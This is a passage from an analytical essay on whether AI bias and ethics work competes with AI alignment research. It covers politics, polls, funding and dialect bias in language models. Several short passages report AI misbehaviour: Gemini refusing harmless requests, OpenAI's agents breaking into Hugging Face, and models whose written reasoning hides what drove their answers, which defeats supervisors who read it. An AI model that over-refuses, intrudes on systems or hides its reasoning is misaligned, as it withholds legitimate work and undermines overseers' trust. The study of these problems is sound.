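Mowshowitz, who says that AI ethics is "poisoning the well", treats Biden's 2023 executive order as central evidence, although Narayanan had cited the same order as helping both coalitions. Others on the safety side blame the Trump administration and technology companies, which they accuse of tying safety to "wokeness" to dismiss fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. They and Mowshowitz agree that the word "safety" was damaged, but disagree about whether this would have happened if nobody had used it to cover bias.

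### Gemini's pictures and the quarrel over a word

In February 2024, Google gave critics a memorable example when users found that the new image generator in its Gemini chatbot drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google's engineers had tuned the system so that a request for football players, for example, would produce people of various ethnicities, but had not allowed for requests where variety was plainly wrong. Separately, the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Google stopped the generator from making pictures of people about three weeks after the launch.

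Two weeks after Google's explanation, Semafor published a report on what "safety" ought to mean. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Yudkowsky wanted separate names for separate projects, because "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks." Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, advised people worried about deepfakes to say "deepfakes". An attendee at that week's meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee feared that "AI safety" would become a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI", because people were using "AI safety" to cover content moderation as well as bioweapons.

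Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, thought the confusion over "safety" was deliberate and helped people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Yudkowsky guessed that people working on AI bias were broadening the word to stop efforts to prevent human extinction. Neither man gave evidence of anyone's intentions. Companies also had an innocent, if self-serving, reason to broaden the word. A filter against slurs protects a company from embarrassment and lawsuits, and calling it a safety measure sounds better than calling it protection from liability.

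Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that "safety" had always had a broad meaning among academics and in companies' trust-and-safety teams. She argued that the people changing the definition were those who wanted to narrow it, such as the founders of Britain's AI Safety Institute. She said American policy also covered teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, and that addressing them all had some support in both parties.

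Nelson has a point about the history. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used the word "safety" for a cleaning robot's mishaps. People who feared extinction had adopted the term around 2015, at least partly because it made their subject sound more respectable, and they welcomed its breadth before they complained about it. But as Albergotti notes, researchers on bias and surveillance had until recently thought they were in entirely separate fields. Nelson's list of bipartisan issues also leaves out race, the issue that was causing the partisan dispute.

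The public took the Gemini affair fairly calmly. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans in the first week of March 2024 about what matters when they choose an AI service. On a seven-point scale, respondents rated safety at 5.65 and efforts to reduce bias at 5.54. Democrats rated both higher than other Americans did, but their gap over bias was smaller than the one between Green Party supporters and other Germans. The survey defined "safety" as preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful output, which is not the same as alignment. It also had no earlier round, so it can't show whether the affair changed anyone's mind.

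The parties differed on AI regulation before Gemini's pictures appeared. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023. Republican officials were less willing than Democrats to support government regulation of AI, including policies on safety, fairness and unemployment, although the two parties agreed more about what AI would do. Since the gap also appeared on unemployment, ordinary Republican distrust of regulation explains it better than dislike of diversity programmes. By 2023, a majority of the Republican officials still supported regulation.

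### Ted Cruz's amendment

In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee took up the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have permanently established the US AI Safety Institute in law. Its backers included three Republicans, Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*.

Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, called the institute "radical". He also complained, MeriTalk reported, that NIST's guidance on generative AI listed the worsening of "historical, societal and systemic biases" among its extraordinary risks. The committee adopted his "no woke AI" amendment, as Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) calls it. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, the amendment would have stopped federal agencies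 from saying that developers should design AI "in an equitable way" or assess its effects on different groups. The committee then passed the bill.

Cruz's speech is good evidence that linking AI safety with bias made it a partisan issue, because he used bias as a reason to oppose a body that also tests for catastrophic risks. But the vote is good evidence against this, because the committee took equity out of the bill and kept the institute. Cruz also had objections that had nothing to do with race. He accused wealthy AI entrepreneurs of hyping their inventions, and another of his amendments would have kept consultants with ties to big technology companies away from AI policy. Dropping bias from the agenda won't reassure a senator who suspects that warnings about AI serve the companies' interests.

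In December 2024, the US AI Safety Institute still had supporters in both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) quotes the Republican senator Mike Rounds praising NIST's AI work as an efficient way to serve the whole government. Groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were lobbying Congress to make the institute permanent.

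### What the Trump administration changed

The new administration soon distanced itself from the word "safety". Vice President JD Vance told the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. In early March, NIST sent a revised agreement to the outside scientists who work with the institute. According to Biometric Update, the agency told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. On 7 March, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, requested any documents in which the institute had used terms such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias".

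In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

These officials grouped "AI safety" with "AI fairness", as the mechanism predicts, but the work changed less. CAISI still tests models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and looks for hidden malicious behaviour in AI systems from rival countries. Some of the change may be substantive, though. CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks", which favours dangers that somebody can already show over those that alignment researchers expect from more capable systems. It also has to defend American companies against foreign regulation that it considers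 burdensome.

Job cuts could have harmed this work more than any change of name. When the administration was considering deep cuts at NIST in February 2025, Fortune (2025) said the institute was under threat because of a general preference for innovation and Trump's hostility to Biden's policies. Neither motive depends on anyone having linked safety to bias.

On 23 July Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its first example is an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of "the Pope, the Founding Fathers, and Vikings", so Google's pictures had become a reason for presidential policy within seventeen months of appearing. The order lets agencies buy only large language models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". A company can show that it complies by disclosing its model's standing instructions,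 specifications or test results. If an agency cancels a contract because the company broke these terms, the company pays to remove the system.

The order applies only to what the government buys, and it warns against regulating how private companies' models behave. It does not use the word "safety", but its drafters did borrow "existential", calling DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI". Ball had earlier criticised Vice President Kamala Harris for applying the word "existential" to deepfakes and facial recognition.

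So the order targets some work on bias and leaves alignment alone. The administration's campaign against state laws drew this distinction less carefully, and it labelled New York's law on catastrophic risk "woke". But officials who already wanted to stop a regulation had good reason to use an insult that their supporters would recognise. The label therefore fits the claim that politicians confused the two issues deliberately at least as well as it fits Mowshowitz's claim.

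### Britain drops bias and keeps alignment

Britain's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. When the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak founded it in 2023, he wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, narrowed that mission. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" and that his department would deal with bias through other programmes.

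*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, in The Independent, reported that Kyle also insisted the institute's work "won't change". Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told the press its focus had been on security from the start. Both statements are hard to reconcile with Sunak's, unless the institute had never done much about bias.

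The institute dropped "safety" from its name and bias from its remit, but it kept working on alignment. In his letter, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research, with money from companies and charities as well as the government. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, suggests that ministers may have wanted to match the language of their American allies, and finds that the institute's fundamental objectives did not change.

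The name of the international AI summits changed from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) treats all these changes as a retreat from checking, before release, that a model can't cause a catastrophe. But it attributes each change to a separate cause, which makes it unlikely that bias explains them all. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) attributes the shift to technological, commercial and political forces. It finds an early sign in the Seoul summit of May 2024, where governments added innovation to the agenda while Biden was still president.

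### What Republican voters think of "safety"

The word "safety" does not seem to have become toxic to most ordinary Republicans. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall for Gallup, reports that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats want the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI develops more slowly. Some of the Republicans may have cared only about data security.

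*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June poll of 1,007 likely voters, used a wider range of wording. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and recruited its sample from people who had volunteered for online surveys. The table shows the share of each party that supported each measure.

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% |
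| Action by Congress on the risk of losing control | 87% | 82% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| Government-led, not company-led, safety standards | 67% | 61% |
| National-security testing of the most capable models | 56% | 65% |

Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of national-security testing, and slightly less supportive of government-led safety standards. This is not a strong reason to say "security" instead of "safety", as both governments now do, because more Republicans supported "safety testing" than "national-security testing". The word "safety" is therefore unlikely to have put them off. They may have disliked the government taking the lead. The six-point gap on safety standards could also easily be chance, since the sample had only about 340 Republicans.

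There appears to be no published experiment in which voters of both parties were asked about the same measure under different labels, such as "AI safety" and "AI security". The polls can show that most Republican voters accept the word "safety", but without such an experiment they cannot show how many more would have supported the same measures under another name.

Other surveys also suggest that Republican and Democratic voters agree about AI risk. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. In October 2026, majorities of both parties told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. Several Republicans in Congress also sponsored general safety bills in 2026. The link with bias therefore seems to have done damage mainly among officials and activists, who have hurt the reputation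 of the word "safety" more than they have hindered safety work.

Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats had become much more hostile and Republicans more favourable, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper links the change to the president's promotion of the industry. If AI becomes a party issue as climate change did, loyalty to the president and his allies may matter more than how Google's AI depicted Vikings.

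Specific harms can also persuade conservatives of the general danger. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the research firm Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026. The script began with current problems, then covered catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation. In the first round, it relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which did not convince conservatives. For the second, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer found catastrophe far-fetched.

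Conservatives then grudgingly accepted regulation, and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. The groups were small, and Engagious rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not fully explain the change. The current problems in the successful script were jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. Racial bias was not among them, so the groups provide no evidence of how conservatives would have reacted to a script that opened with a hiring tool that ranks Black applicants lower.

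## Do money and researchers move from one field to the other?

Work on bias can take money and researchers from alignment only if the two fields draw on the same funders and researchers. If they do, the fields compete, because a foundation can spend a dollar only once and a doctoral student usually writes only one thesis.

### Do the same people do both kinds of research?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general conferences on AI or language processing, and three specialised in ethics or trustworthy AI. They then drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "racial bias", and kept any paper that matched at least one.

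In a trial that included 75 unrelated papers, the safety keyword list wrongly matched 41.3% of them and the ethics list 56%. So the researchers used a language model to screen titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main subject was something else, which left 6,442. A paper that matched keywords from only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and one that matched both lists counted as mixed. The researchers sorted authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers.

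| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with one paper | 8,401 (52.1%) | 6,261 (38.8%) | 1,464 (9.1%) |
| Authors with two or more | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field, whereas only about half would if specialists picked co-authors at random. But this figure seems to leave out every collaboration that involves a mixed author, and mixed authors are just over half of the people in the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that safety specialists do 73.5% of their collaborating with one another, and ethics specialists 68.2%. These percentages fit the overall 83.1% exactly if collaborations with mixed authors are excluded.

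Those mixed authors are the best evidence that the two fields share a pool of researchers. If researchers chose each paper's subject at random, in the proportions shown in the table's first row, 59% of authors with two papers would be mixed, as would a higher share of those with three or four. The actual figure is 51%. Researchers tend to stick to one field, but many publish in both.

Roytburg and Miller also measured the distance between the fields by counting the co-authorship links needed to connect one researcher to another. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58% of the shortest chains between safety specialists and ethics specialists. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people who connect them.

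To see how much of this could arise by chance, they compared the real network with two null models, artificial networks that lack the pattern under test. One keeps every collaboration but shuffles the "safety" and "ethics" labels among authors. The other keeps each author's number of links but rewires them at random. With shuffled labels, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the shortest chains, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific people who connect the whole network, and has nothing to do with safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller call the connection extremely fragile because the top 1%'s share falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors, but it also falls to zero in both null models.

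Their better evidence of a gap is the share of pairs that a chain of a given length connects.

| Steps | Two safety specialists | Two ethics specialists | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the labels were shuffled, five steps would connect 21.5% of the mixed pairs instead of 16.9%. The gap is real but modest, and by seven steps it is no longer statistically significant. At five and seven steps, an ethics specialist is easier to reach from a safety specialist than from another ethics specialist, so ethics research seems to be the more scattered field.

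The keyword lists also make it harder to separate work on specific harms from work on general safety problems. The safety list includes "guardrails", "jailbreaking" and "explainability", and the language model's instructions included a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of safety research. Much of the research counted as safety may therefore be work on product safeguards. The study also leaves out journals, preprints and companies' technical reports, where much alignment research appears.

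Co-authorship data can't show whether anybody changed fields. A mixed author may have moved from bias to alignment, moved the other way, or worked on both throughout. Sorting each author's papers by date could show which, but Roytburg and Miller did not do this. The separation they found makes it less likely that the fields recruit directly from each other, since people seldom recruit colleagues they have never worked with. It doesn't rule out competition for newcomers, because a student who chooses to study biased hiring tools instead of deceptive models never appears in the data as a loss to alignment.

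Competition for space at conferences looks weaker. At the nine general conferences, safety and ethics papers together made up about 5% of the total. If an extra bias paper displaced another paper at random, the chance of displacing a safety paper would be below one in twenty. That chance would be higher if organisers reserved a fixed number of places for "responsible AI", or if both kinds of paper needed the same few reviewers.

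### Growth makes poaching less necessary

A field can grow by recruiting newcomers instead of taking people from the other field. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, counted 1,278 papers on responsible AI at leading conferences in 2024, up from 992 the year before. Its definition of responsible AI includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency, so the total covers parts of both fields.

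The alignment workforce has grown as well. In September 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated on LessWrong that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, compared with about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 worked on technical problems. McAleese counted the staff of organisations that focus on safety, which helps explain why the total is much lower than the 9,634 authors Roytburg and Miller found who had written only on "safety". Most of those authors had a single paper in the collection, and many probably think of themselves as working on robustness or security.

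Researchers, meanwhile, have many more specific harms to study. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the newest AI Index, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The database relies heavily on English-language news, so part of the rise may reflect journalists' growing interest.

This growth rules out the claim that alignment shrinks as work on bias expands, but alignment might have grown faster without the competition. A hundred more alignment researchers would matter a great deal to a field of 600 but would barely change the conference totals.

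### Different funders, with some exceptions

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of alignment research. It directed the $336 million that AlgorithmWatch complained about, and it also funds work on pandemics, global health and farm animals.

Most of the large funding for work on social harms comes from elsewhere. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced a coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. Ford had already funded the Algorithmic Justice League. The coalition's subjects include democracy, education, culture and jobs, so only part of the money will go to work on bias. The $500 million is also a promise, so it isn't directly comparable with the $336 million, which is a running total of past grants.

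These funders fit Scott Alexander's guess that the two causes do not share a budget. Some newer donors, who want to do something about AI but have not decided what, may be exceptions. An article about a racist algorithm could well determine where they give.

Governments are more likely to fund both fields from one budget. The US National Science Foundation ran a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon from 2019, and in 2023 it started one on safe learning systems with Open Philanthropy. Each partner contributed money for the subject it cared about, which reduced the competition between the fields.

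In 2025, research on specific harms lost public money when the National Science Foundation cancelled grants that it connected with diversity or misinformation. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for more research on interpretability and control. This is the opposite of what we would expect if concern with bias drew money away from general safety. There is also no evidence that money from the cancelled grants went to alignment research, and the administration would have wanted to cancel them even without alignment research to fund.

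Research on charity gives some idea of what happens when donors do overlap. In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) studied how major fundraising appeals affect donations to the charity making the appeal and to other charities. Donations to the charity making the appeal rose, and no later fall cancelled the gain. Donations to other charities also rose at first, but then fell by enough to offset the rise, because donors had given earlier than they otherwise would have.

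Suppose a woman gives $50 to an animal shelter every December. In June she sees an appeal for earthquake victims, gives $100, and sends the shelter its $50 early. In December she gives the shelter nothing. Over the year, the shelter has lost nothing and the earthquake charity has gained $100, so the displacement ratio is zero. A researcher who looked only at June would see one cause helping another, and one who looked only at December would see crowding out.

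The American Economic Association (2022) summarises the result as an increase in total charitable giving, which is encouraging for alignment. But in Scharf and colleagues' model, the pattern they observed is possible only if donors can substitute "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from giving, between charities and over time. So donors do treat causes as partly interchangeable, even though the other charities did not lose out overall.

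The study concerns giving in response to big public appeals, but most alignment money comes from a few very large donors with professional staff. A grant officer with a fixed annual budget can't double it in response to a moving story. The finding therefore applies best to small donors and to the two causes' public campaigns.

### Inside companies, everyone draws on the same budget

An AI company's executives can quickly move an engineer from alignment to bias testing, or give one team's processors to another. Outsiders see little of this because leading developers don't publish how they divide staff and computing power among bias testing, product safeguards and alignment. Developers have also become more secretive in general. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in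 2025.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team had never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

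Leike blamed products rather than bias research. In public posts on leaving, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. He listed societal impact, alignment and security among the subjects that deserved more of the company's effort. His account is one-sided, since he was a disappointed manager about to join a competitor, Anthropic, but his grievance also gave him every reason to name any other work that had taken his team's computing power.

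Teams that worked on ethics had already met a similar fate:

- Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, in December 2020, though the company described this as a resignation. It fired the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, two months later.
- Twitter laid off nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.
- Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team in early 2023. The team had once had about 30 people, and a reorganisation had already cut it to seven.
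- Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products.

These cases have different causes. Gebru's departure followed a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and Musk was cutting staff throughout Twitter. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets its internal rules, but the technology newsletter Platformer obtained a recording in which an executive told the ethics team that the company's leaders were pushing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. At Meta, the staff moved straight into product work.

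Ethics and alignment teams both lost resources within about two years because companies were rushing to release products. If bias work had been taking resources from alignment, companies should have protected their ethics teams while alignment teams shrank. There is also no sign that Microsoft or Meta cut ethics staff to hire alignment researchers.

Companies' published test results show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI checked which benchmarks, or standard tests, developers had reported for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all the developers reported results on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and programming. On tests of responsible AI, including one for bias and several for security, most entries were blank. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers also run private tests, and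 fairness is hard to reduce to a single score because a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. But published results were missing for both bias and security, while those for product performance were nearly complete.

System cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's tests and risks, also show no sign that attention to bias is displacing attention to alignment. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, has chapters on alignment and on the model's possible welfare, while bias is covered in a subsection of the chapter on safeguards. However, page counts are a poor measure of staff time, and Anthropic's founders care more about extreme risk than most of the industry does.

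The complaint that work on specific harms takes researchers away from general safety is more plausible for product safeguards than for bias research. The engineers who can stop a chatbot from insulting customers or writing malware have many of the same skills as alignment researchers, and a company in a hurry to release a model will assign them to whatever could embarrass it soon. That may be a racial failure, as with Gemini's pictures, but the pressure comes from the release date. If complaints about bias stopped, the company would probably move the same engineers to the next obstacle to a launch. Only companies' internal staffing records could confirm this.

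### How experts rank discrimination and misalignment

Someone who has to divide one budget might ask experts which problem is worse. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries a version of this question. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It covered 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025.

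For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm such as systematic global oppression. They did this once assuming companies and governments carry on as now, and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective precautions.

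The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. When all the experts picked the three risks that most concerned them, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. Neither discrimination nor misalignment was in the top five in either ranking.

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at about 17% if nothing changes and 9% with precautions. Only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10% with precautions, and none fell below 5%. Discrimination was not among the five, so its figure is also between 5% and 10%, which puts the two estimates closer together than either side's rhetoric suggests.

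The experts gave different reasons for their estimates. One thought biased decisions in hiring, insurance and lending would cost more than $2 billion a year, which is serious but well short of the catastrophic level. Another was certain that the harm from discrimination would be "substantial" or "severe", and put the chance of catastrophe at zero. The 9% average for misalignment combines the estimates of experts who thought the danger implausible with current systems and others who thought it could become catastrophic very fast.

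The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities", which had the highest chance of catastrophe at 21.5%, includes harm from misaligned systems that can deceive people, so an alignment researcher could fairly count part of that score as belonging to their field. Someone who studies discrimination could say the same of "concentration of power", which covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

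Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. The experts were also asked how bad each problem is, but not how much good another million dollars would do. Funders need to know the latter more, because a moderate problem with a cheap remedy can deserve money before a terrible one that nobody knows how to reduce.

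The panel's experts could claim knowledge of any number of the 24 risks, and on average they claimed more than eight. One hundred said they knew about discrimination, 125 about misalignment and 163 about opacity. People who assess AI risk for a living are apparently less specialised than people who write conference papers about it, and their employers could move them between subjects fairly easily.

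Saeri and colleagues also asked experts who should deal with each of the 24 risks. For nearly all of them, the experts gave high or primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models, along with governments and standards bodies. So they want the same few companies to handle both discrimination and misalignment, out of budgets that outsiders can't inspect. The last round ended months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the experts might well rank misalignment higher today.

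## Is racial bias a failure of alignment or a different problem?

The research suggests that much of the racial bias in language models is a failure of alignment, but that deciding what fair treatment requires is a separate problem and some ways of reducing bias do nothing for alignment. The more the two problems overlap, the less they compete for money and engineers, because work on one is partly work on the other.

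Suppose a company trains a model on its managers' past hiring decisions. The company wants good employees, but the training rewards agreement with the managers. If the managers tended to pass over Black applicants, the model will probably learn to do the same, even when applications don't state race. A cleaning robot that hides a spill under a sheet has a similar fault. In both cases the designers rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted, and the mistake is hard to find because the system is opaque.

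Language models acquire many of their faults by learning to predict text from the web. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this text contains both hate speech and instructions for making bombs, so a model can produce either for the same reason. Developers then try to suppress both by training the model on human feedback, in which people compare its answers and developers reward the kind people prefer.

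### A patch and a repair

In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, which sorts pictures automatically, had put photographs of him and a friend, both Black, in an album labelled "Gorillas". Google apologised, said it was working on better recognition of dark-skinned faces, and removed the label. In 2018 Wired found that searching the app for gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys returned nothing, and in 2023 the New York Times found that the app still couldn't find gorillas.

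Removing the label was a patch that blocked one output without fixing its cause. A repair would have enabled the software to tell people from apes. The patch did protect people from that insult immediately, which a half-finished repair might not have done. But Google learned nothing from it about why the software had failed, and the patch could not prevent other mistakes of the same kind.

Outsiders can often tell whether a fix addresses the underlying problem or only its symptoms by trying cases the engineers did not have in mind. Google's later attempt to make the people in Gemini's pictures more diverse failed this test when users asked for pictures of Vikings.

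### Prejudice that human feedback did not remove

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a standard safety method can act as a patch. The study adapts a technique from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard English. One version of a tweet might begin "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the other "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, they asked 12 language models what the writer was like and compared the probabilities each model gave to various adjectives.

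GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two of the models tested that were trained on human feedback, associated African Americans with positive words such as "brilliant" when the question named the group. When only the dialect differed, they associated speakers of African American English with negative words such as "lazy". Hofmann and colleagues also set up imaginary trials in which a defendant's words were the only evidence. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the defendant used African American English and 62.1% when the defendant used standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

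The researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, to see what the feedback had changed. The table shows how favourable each model's five strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Cue | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The question names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| The text is in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

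The improvement in the top row is large, while the change in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the usual feedback data include no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. They worry that developers will see open prejudice fall and conclude that they have solved the problem. If so, the complaint about patches would be right on both counts, since the bias would remain and developers would become less careful. But the experiment measured only the models, not how developers responded. It also compared just one pair of models, which probably differed in more than human feedback, and courts don't decide murder cases from a tweet, as the models were asked to do.

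Human feedback may even add to the prejudice. Developers usually train a second system, a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to train the first. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on text in African American English and often scored such text lower. That is a fault in the reward, as with the cleaning robot. The dialect is also rare in training data, making up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major collections. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists poor performance on inputs unlike the training data among its five general problems, so dialect bias may combine two of them.

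The models in Hofmann and colleagues' study are now several generations old. In tests, later models still showed the prejudice, though less consistently. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models by having them rate two dialect versions of the same tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three tended to give standard English higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. The gaps mostly grew when a model rated both versions of a tweet together, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. A model asked to rank job applicants makes the same kind of comparison.

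In these comparisons, labeling each tweet's dialect widened the gap in two of the models, contrary to what the 2024 results would suggest. So human feedback does not reliably suppress even open prejudice. However, the models were rating tweets rather than people, and a low score for "sophistication" may partly reflect informal wording.

Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it to give each tweet in African American English the score it had already given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for incoherence and unsophistication but grew for aggression and rudeness. When it rated them side by side, the opposite happened. The training changed the model's parameters, but it was still a patch, because it didn't reduce the bias for any of these traits in both formats.

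*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with questions about tenants, neighbours and roommates. A statement in African American English made negative adjectives about 17% more probable on average, and all ten models showed an increase when the question was about a roommate. But the effect was only modestly larger than that of trivial differences, such as whether someone liked red or blue. The dialect also made both words in some pairs of opposites more probable, such as "dirty" and "clean" for a roommate, so part of the effect may be confusion rather than a stereotype.

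### Written reasoning that leaves race out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A supervisor could read this reasoning to check for racial bias, or for signs that a model is working towards a goal its developers did not choose. Both checks depend on whether the text includes what influenced the answer.

Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation often leaves out what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions about two people who differed in a trait such as race. Each question included a weak piece of evidence about each person, and a second version swapped the evidence. A model that reasoned from the evidence should have changed its answer, but the models often gave the stereotyped answer both times and cited whichever evidence supported it, without mentioning the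 stereotype. The paper found the same problem with influences unrelated to race. When the correct option in every worked example was "(A)", the models chose "(A)" more often and justified it with other reasons.

Models built to reason at length have the same weakness. In 2025 Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, put hints about the answer into questions. The rate at which models disclosed the hints they used was often below 20%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints while relying on one. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a more encouraging study, in which reasoning models were substantially more likely than ordinary ones to disclose an influence, but that study used only one kind of hint.

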